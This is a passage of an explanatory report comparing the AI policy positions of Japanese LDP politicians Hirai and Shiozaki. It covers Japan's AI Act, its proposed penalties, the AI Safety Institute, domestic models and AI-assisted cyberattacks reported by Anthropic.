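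Hirai was not on the study group or among its witnesses either. His link to the Act is through the headquarters he leads, which oversaw the project team and later took credit for the law. That claim is the headquarters' and not Hirai's own account of the Act. The best-documented links between the party's plan and the government's work are Ikegai and Tonomura, along with Okada, who sat on the AI Strategy Council above the study group.

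### The return of penalties

*AI White Paper 2.0*, which the LDP published in May 2026, a year after the Act passed, called for "designing trust" through a combination of regulation, technical controls and public understanding of AI. It argued that Japan could no longer wait for a serious accident before starting to legislate. It cited a cyber-espionage operation, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, in which AI had carried out most of the attack, and Anthropic's Mythos model, which could find large numbers of unknown flaws in major software.

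The party asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for companies that refuse Article 16 requests in bad faith. It argued, as the lawyers had in 2024, that Japan must not know less than the United States, Europe and China in an emergency. It also revived the idea of safety reports for AI that is especially important to society's infrastructure, but asked the government only to keep examining whether the reports were necessary. Meanwhile, officials would use their existing powers more actively, for instance by asking AI companies to explain outputs that infringe copyright.

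Many of the other proposals were about expertise. The party wanted the AI Safety Institute to pay salaries high enough to attract leading engineers, and to measure itself against its British counterpart. It wanted officials to keep reading the safety documents that developers publish and to share their assessment of the cyber risks across government. It also wanted Japan to lead international talks on when to audit very powerful models and how to contain them if they became a threat.

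The government soon went further than the party had asked. In July, it promised in its second basic plan to keep reviewing the Act. On 11 November, a Cabinet Office working group proposed that companies whose AI exceeds a certain level of performance should have safety duties and report to the government, which could issue orders backed by penalties, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI Act Review* (2026). A week later, the group published an outline covering models that people could misuse for cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The rules would include foreign companies, and penalties would apply only to companies that failed to report or disobeyed an order, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported.

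On 27 November the government's AI strategy panel outlined a bill to amend the Act, according to *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026). The bill would let officials inspect companies with inadequate safety measures. Companies that disobeyed an order could face fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000), and individuals could face up to a year in prison, according to *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026). The maximum fine is tiny for a company such as Google and far below the EU's maximum of €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

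The bill is much closer to the 2024 draft than to the Act it would amend. Like the draft, it singles out the most capable models and combines safety duties with reports, inspections and penalties. The biggest difference from the draft is that the government would choose the models by their performance and potential for misuse instead of their scale and purpose. This change addresses the study group's objection to regulating by size.

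## Where Hirai's and Shiozaki's emphases differ

Shiozaki's public statements on AI are mostly about how Japan can compete. He wants Japan to use foreign general-purpose models, focus its own efforts where it has an advantage, and regulate the risks. Hirai mainly warned about cyberattacks in a short opening remark at a party hearing in October 2026. Their statements don't contradict each other. The comparison is uneven because it uses three statements by Shiozaki and only one by Hirai.

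| Date | Speaker | Occasion | Main point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 June 2023 | Shiozaki | Nikkei symposium on generative AI | Relying only on a Japanese model would be dangerous |
| Summer 2023 | Shiozaki | New Context Conference, Tokyo | Japan won't build another "Battleship Yamato" |
| 15 January 2026 | Shiozaki | MLex news report | Specialised Japanese models will complement American general ones |
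| 13 October 2026 | Hirai | LDP hearing with Jack Clark of Anthropic | AI has very probably played a part in recent cyberattacks |

### Domestic models

At the New Context Conference, Shiozaki explained the party's policy on a "Japanese ChatGPT". CNET Japan quoted him in its headline, which appears in English on a page by nishio, *We won't build the Battleship Yamato anymore*.

The *Yamato* was the pride of Japan's navy in the Second World War. It and its sister ship were the heaviest battleships ever built, but the *Yamato* entered service in December 1941, just as aircraft carriers were making battleships obsolete. American aircraft sank it in April 1945. In Japan the ship has become shorthand for a huge national project that is out of date by the time it is ready.

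Applied to AI, the comparison is a warning against spending heavily on one giant Japanese model to rival ChatGPT. The page has only the headline and a brief summary, without Shiozaki's own explanation, but he made a similar argument at the Nikkei symposium. He acknowledged that some people had high hopes for a "Hinomaru LLM", a large language model that the state and industry would build together, nicknamed after the Japanese flag. He thought it dangerous to bet everything on such a model when generative AI was advancing daily and even the next few years were hard to foresee. Nikkei reported him as saying that it was more rational to team up with leading foreign companies.

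This is milder than the line about the *Yamato*. Shiozaki also expected Japanese technology to emerge, as long as Japan used AI and did applied research at the same time. He objected to a single all-or-nothing project, not to domestic AI in general.

Shiozaki's slogan for the alternative was "from Sekigahara to Okehazama". At Sekigahara in 1600, two huge armies fought for control of Japan. At Okehazama in 1560, the warlord Oda Nobunaga surprised a much larger army with a few thousand men and killed its commander. Shiozaki wanted Japan to win as Nobunaga had, with a small elite force, quick thinking and knowledge of the ground. The government would help by securing computing power and giving companies access to Japanese digital data held by institutions such as the National Diet Library. He thought even the shrinking population could be an advantage, because it would push Japan to find uses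 for AI before other countries needed them.

The analogy works well for applications but poorly for general-purpose models. Quick thinking can't replace the enormous computing power needed to train such a model, and a developer has to keep beating its rivals as they release new versions. At the same symposium, Masanori Kusunoki, a senior official at the Digital Agency, compared generative AI to web browsers 25 years earlier, when the question was whether to compete by making browsers or by building things that ran on them. Shiozaki had mostly chosen to compete through what could be built on generative AI.

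He still held this position in January 2026, when he said that Japan was not looking to compete head-to-head with American models such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, and that local models trained for specific uses would complement foreign general-purpose ones (Kwaak, 2026, *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models*). By then Shiozaki was describing a more definite role for Japanese developers than in 2023, when he had talked mainly about partnerships and applied research.

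The government has moved in a direction that closely fits Shiozaki's January description, though there is no evidence that he was responsible. In July 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi promised public and private investment in "vertical AI", meaning AI for a particular field, and in "physical AI", which controls robots and other machines. According to the Prime Minister's Office, her priority areas were those that would make industry more competitive or relieve labour shortages, and strategic ones such as defence and cybersecurity.

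Specialisation has two weaknesses. General models may become good enough at specialist tasks to take much of the market Shiozaki wants for Japanese models. And if a Japanese system needs an American model, Japan is still subject to the American supplier's prices and terms.

Hirai's reported remarks in October 2026 didn't cover domestic models. The headquarters he leads has called for "AI sovereignty", but that is a collective position.

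### Binding rules and the Hiroshima AI Process

Shiozaki has supported regulation without specifying how strict it should be. He ended his 2023 speech by promising to deal with risks through "appropriate regulation" while looking for a way for Japan to win. In January 2026, he described a future that the reporter, Kwaak, paraphrased as "framed by regulations". Neither statement includes a position on penalties or special duties for frontier developers. "Appropriate regulation" could describe either the law without penalties that Japan passed in 2025 or the stricter bill that followed.

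Hiroyuki Sanbe, a lawyer who had helped with the 2023 white paper, was more specific at the same symposium, arguing that Japan needed AI laws similar to those of the United States and Europe because they would make it easier for companies to export, invest abroad and buy other companies. He opposed both rigid control and having no law at all. Nikkei also reported his argument that complying with a suitable law could be a weapon and a shield for a business. Shiozaki had run the team that Sanbe advised, so he must have known this argument well, but he didn't make it in his own speech.

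He gave more prominence to the Hiroshima AI Process and opened with it. He described it as an international framework for discussing generative AI that came out of the previous month's G7 summit in Hiroshima, and said that Japan had to plan for the changes AI would bring as part of its national strategy. He also outlined the Process at the New Context Conference, alongside the party's own proposals. In June 2023 there was little more to say about it, because the G7 had agreed to discuss generative AI but had not yet written any rules.

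Shiozaki claimed no personal credit for the Process in his Nikkei speech. The McCain Institute's biography says he played a "central role" in it, but this is hard to reconcile with the dates. He had moved to the health ministry by the time the G7 leaders published their guidelines and code of conduct. He could have influenced the start of the Process through the party, or given advice later, but the biography doesn't specify which.

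Japan had also been working on the subject for years before he entered parliament. Nikkei's report on the symposium included a timeline that began in 2016, when Japan hosted a meeting of G7 ministers in Takamatsu that discussed the need for international debate on AI. The timeline also included the G20's agreement on AI principles in Osaka in 2019. Yoichi Iida, a special negotiator at the communications ministry who also spoke at the symposium, had the impression that Europeans saw AI as something to control while Japanese people saw it as something to live with. He thought this gave Japan an advantage.

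In December 2023 the LDP wanted to go further, and argued in an emergency proposal on AI safety that the world was already looking beyond rule-making to practical safety work, such as the new British and American safety institutes and guidelines on secure AI systems from agencies in 18 countries. Hirai headed the headquarters that issued the proposal, and Shiozaki was no longer on the AI team.

Hirai's reported remarks at the October 2026 hearing didn't include a view on binding rules. The subject was topical, since less than a month later a government working group proposed duties and penalties for developers of powerful models. But his silence at one hearing is not evidence that he opposed the plan.

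### Security threats

The hearing on 13 October was the headquarters' first meeting since "AI" was added to its name. The guest was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude. Hirai opened the meeting by telling members that AI had very probably been involved in recent cyberattacks. According to Nihon Jiji Shimbun, which based its report on the party's announcement, he added that generations who use AI as a matter of course and those who don't will differ in their feel for it and in their "sense of crisis".

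Hirai's remark about generations could mean that people who rarely use AI underestimate what attackers can do with it, or that they find it more frightening because it is unfamiliar. A survey the government cited in 2025 found more anxiety among people who had not used AI. However, given the subject of the meeting, Hirai was probably more concerned with whether people understand the threat accurately than with their general anxiety.

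He was probably thinking of a series of break-ins at Japanese companies that had exposed personal information. Four days earlier, Masaaki Taira, who leads the party's separate cybersecurity headquarters, had called the situation an "emergency" at a meeting of that body, Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported. The party's account of Hirai's remarks contains no evidence that AI had a role in any particular break-in.

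As a general claim, though, it is well supported. In the espionage operation that *AI White Paper 2.0* cited, attackers used Anthropic's coding tool against about 30 organisations. Anthropic, which detected the attackers in September 2025 and linked them to the Chinese state, estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people made decisions at only about four to six points in each operation. In September 2026 the company described another group, apparently working for Russian intelligence, that had automated much of its work, from developing tools to stealing data. Its more than 20 known targets included Ukrainian and other European government bodies and maritime agencies in Asia.

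These reports come from Anthropic, which sells AI and has an interest in appearing vigilant. But admitting that attackers had used its product was hardly good publicity, and the company had records that few outsiders could see. At the hearing, Clark gave examples of attacks and discussed how AI might develop, but the party didn't publish the details.

Members responded by asking for closer cooperation between Anthropic, the government's National Cybersecurity Office and Japan's AI Safety Institute. Anthropic had already signed a cooperation agreement with the institute in October 2025, the week it opened its Tokyo office. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also spoke to the LDP's digital policy headquarters during his visit that month.

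Two months later, the headquarters and its AI and web3 subcommittee jointly recommended that the institute aim to have developers around the world commission it to test frontier models before release. The institute would at first rely on other organisations for some of the technical work, and later do that work itself. It would also become better at evaluating both attacks by AI and defences that use AI.

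The party asked the government to increase the institute's staff from 30 to 60 and to have every ministry send staff there. It also wanted the Cabinet Office to share responsibility for the institute and help fund it. Takaichi set a target of 200 staff, about the size of the British institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Response to the Recommendations of the LDP's AI and Web3 Subcommittee*.

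The plan depended on developers submitting their models voluntarily. A company with a model that might do badly would have a reason to go elsewhere or skip the test. The institute would still gain expertise, which the government would need if it later made testing compulsory.

The institute has since done some of this work by testing how well models could develop attack code. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported that the openly available Chinese model GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 points out of 16 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22. The institute called the ability of the open models "limited". The results are useful for judging models that anyone can download and modify, but of little use for judging stronger ones such as Anthropic's Mythos.

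The recommendation is good evidence of the headquarters' priorities but weaker evidence of Hirai's, because it names neither him nor Shiozaki. The hearing is somewhat better evidence of Hirai's priorities, because he spoke in person and the head of a body normally helps decide what it discusses first.

Even so, security is not distinctively Hirai's issue within the party, since Taira is the LDP's lead politician on cybersecurity. In May 2026 Taira's headquarters made an emergency proposal about Mythos, and he argued that Japan had to involve large American technology companies in its response, according to Jiji Press's *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"* (2026). Hirai's headquarters did much what Taira had recommended when it invited Clark.

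Shiozaki mentioned "risks" in his 2023 speech but didn't discuss cyberattacks. However, the team he ran had already listed national security among the areas where Japan might need new laws.

### AI in government

Neither man said much in these statements about officials' own use of AI. Shiozaki came closest, but in 2023 he presented the government mainly as a supplier of data and computing power to companies. Hirai's comment about people who use AI as a matter of course could apply to officials, though he was talking about differences between generations.

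The headquarters has treated AI as part of a much larger job. Its 2023 programme, set out in the LDP's *Digital Nippon 2023*, also covered cloud services, data, the recruitment of digital specialists and ways to run parliament more efficiently. A politician who leads such a body has to think about the systems and records that AI in government depends on, even when AI isn't the topic.

The government's case for using AI resembles Shiozaki's argument about population. In slides from February 2026 about Gennai, its AI system for civil servants, the Digital Agency argued that a country with fewer workers could not maintain public services without AI. It also expected companies to invest more once the government had shown that it could use AI safely. Takaichi had ordered ministries to make Gennai available to more than 100,000 officials from May 2026.

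### Office, date and audience

Much of the contrast comes from the circumstances in which the two men spoke. In 2023 Shiozaki was promoting a new national strategy to people who might invest in it. About 18% of those who had registered for the Nikkei symposium by the day of the event worked in information and communications, 16% in manufacturing and only 3% in public service. A speech on how Japan could win suited them better than one on criminal penalties or hackers.

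Hirai was opening a closed party meeting about cyberattacks, with an expert witness waiting to speak, so a long statement on industrial policy would have been odd. He was also speaking more than three years after Shiozaki's June 2023 symposium speech. Anthropic described the 2025 operation as the first documented large-scale cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human involvement, so Shiozaki had no comparable case to discuss when he spoke.

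Shiozaki's position may conflict with the party's later policy, rather than with Hirai's position, on how ambitious Japan should be with its own models. In January 2026 Shiozaki said that Japan was not trying to match the best American models. Four months later the party published *AI White Paper 2.0*, which set a target of producing a basis for AI agents at the level of the world's top models by 2027. The two positions are compatible if the project mainly serves robots and other specialised systems, but the target is hard to reconcile with leaving general-purpose models to the Americans.

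Shiozaki may have changed his mind in those four months, or he may have been describing the policy as it stood in January. MLex is also an English-language news service for people who follow regulation, many of them at foreign companies, and they would have been glad to hear that Japan wanted to complement American models. Hirai leads the headquarters whose subcommittee set the target, but the target isn't necessarily his personal view. Five months after it was published, he hosted a co-founder of Anthropic, whose Claude is one of the models that Japan would have to match.
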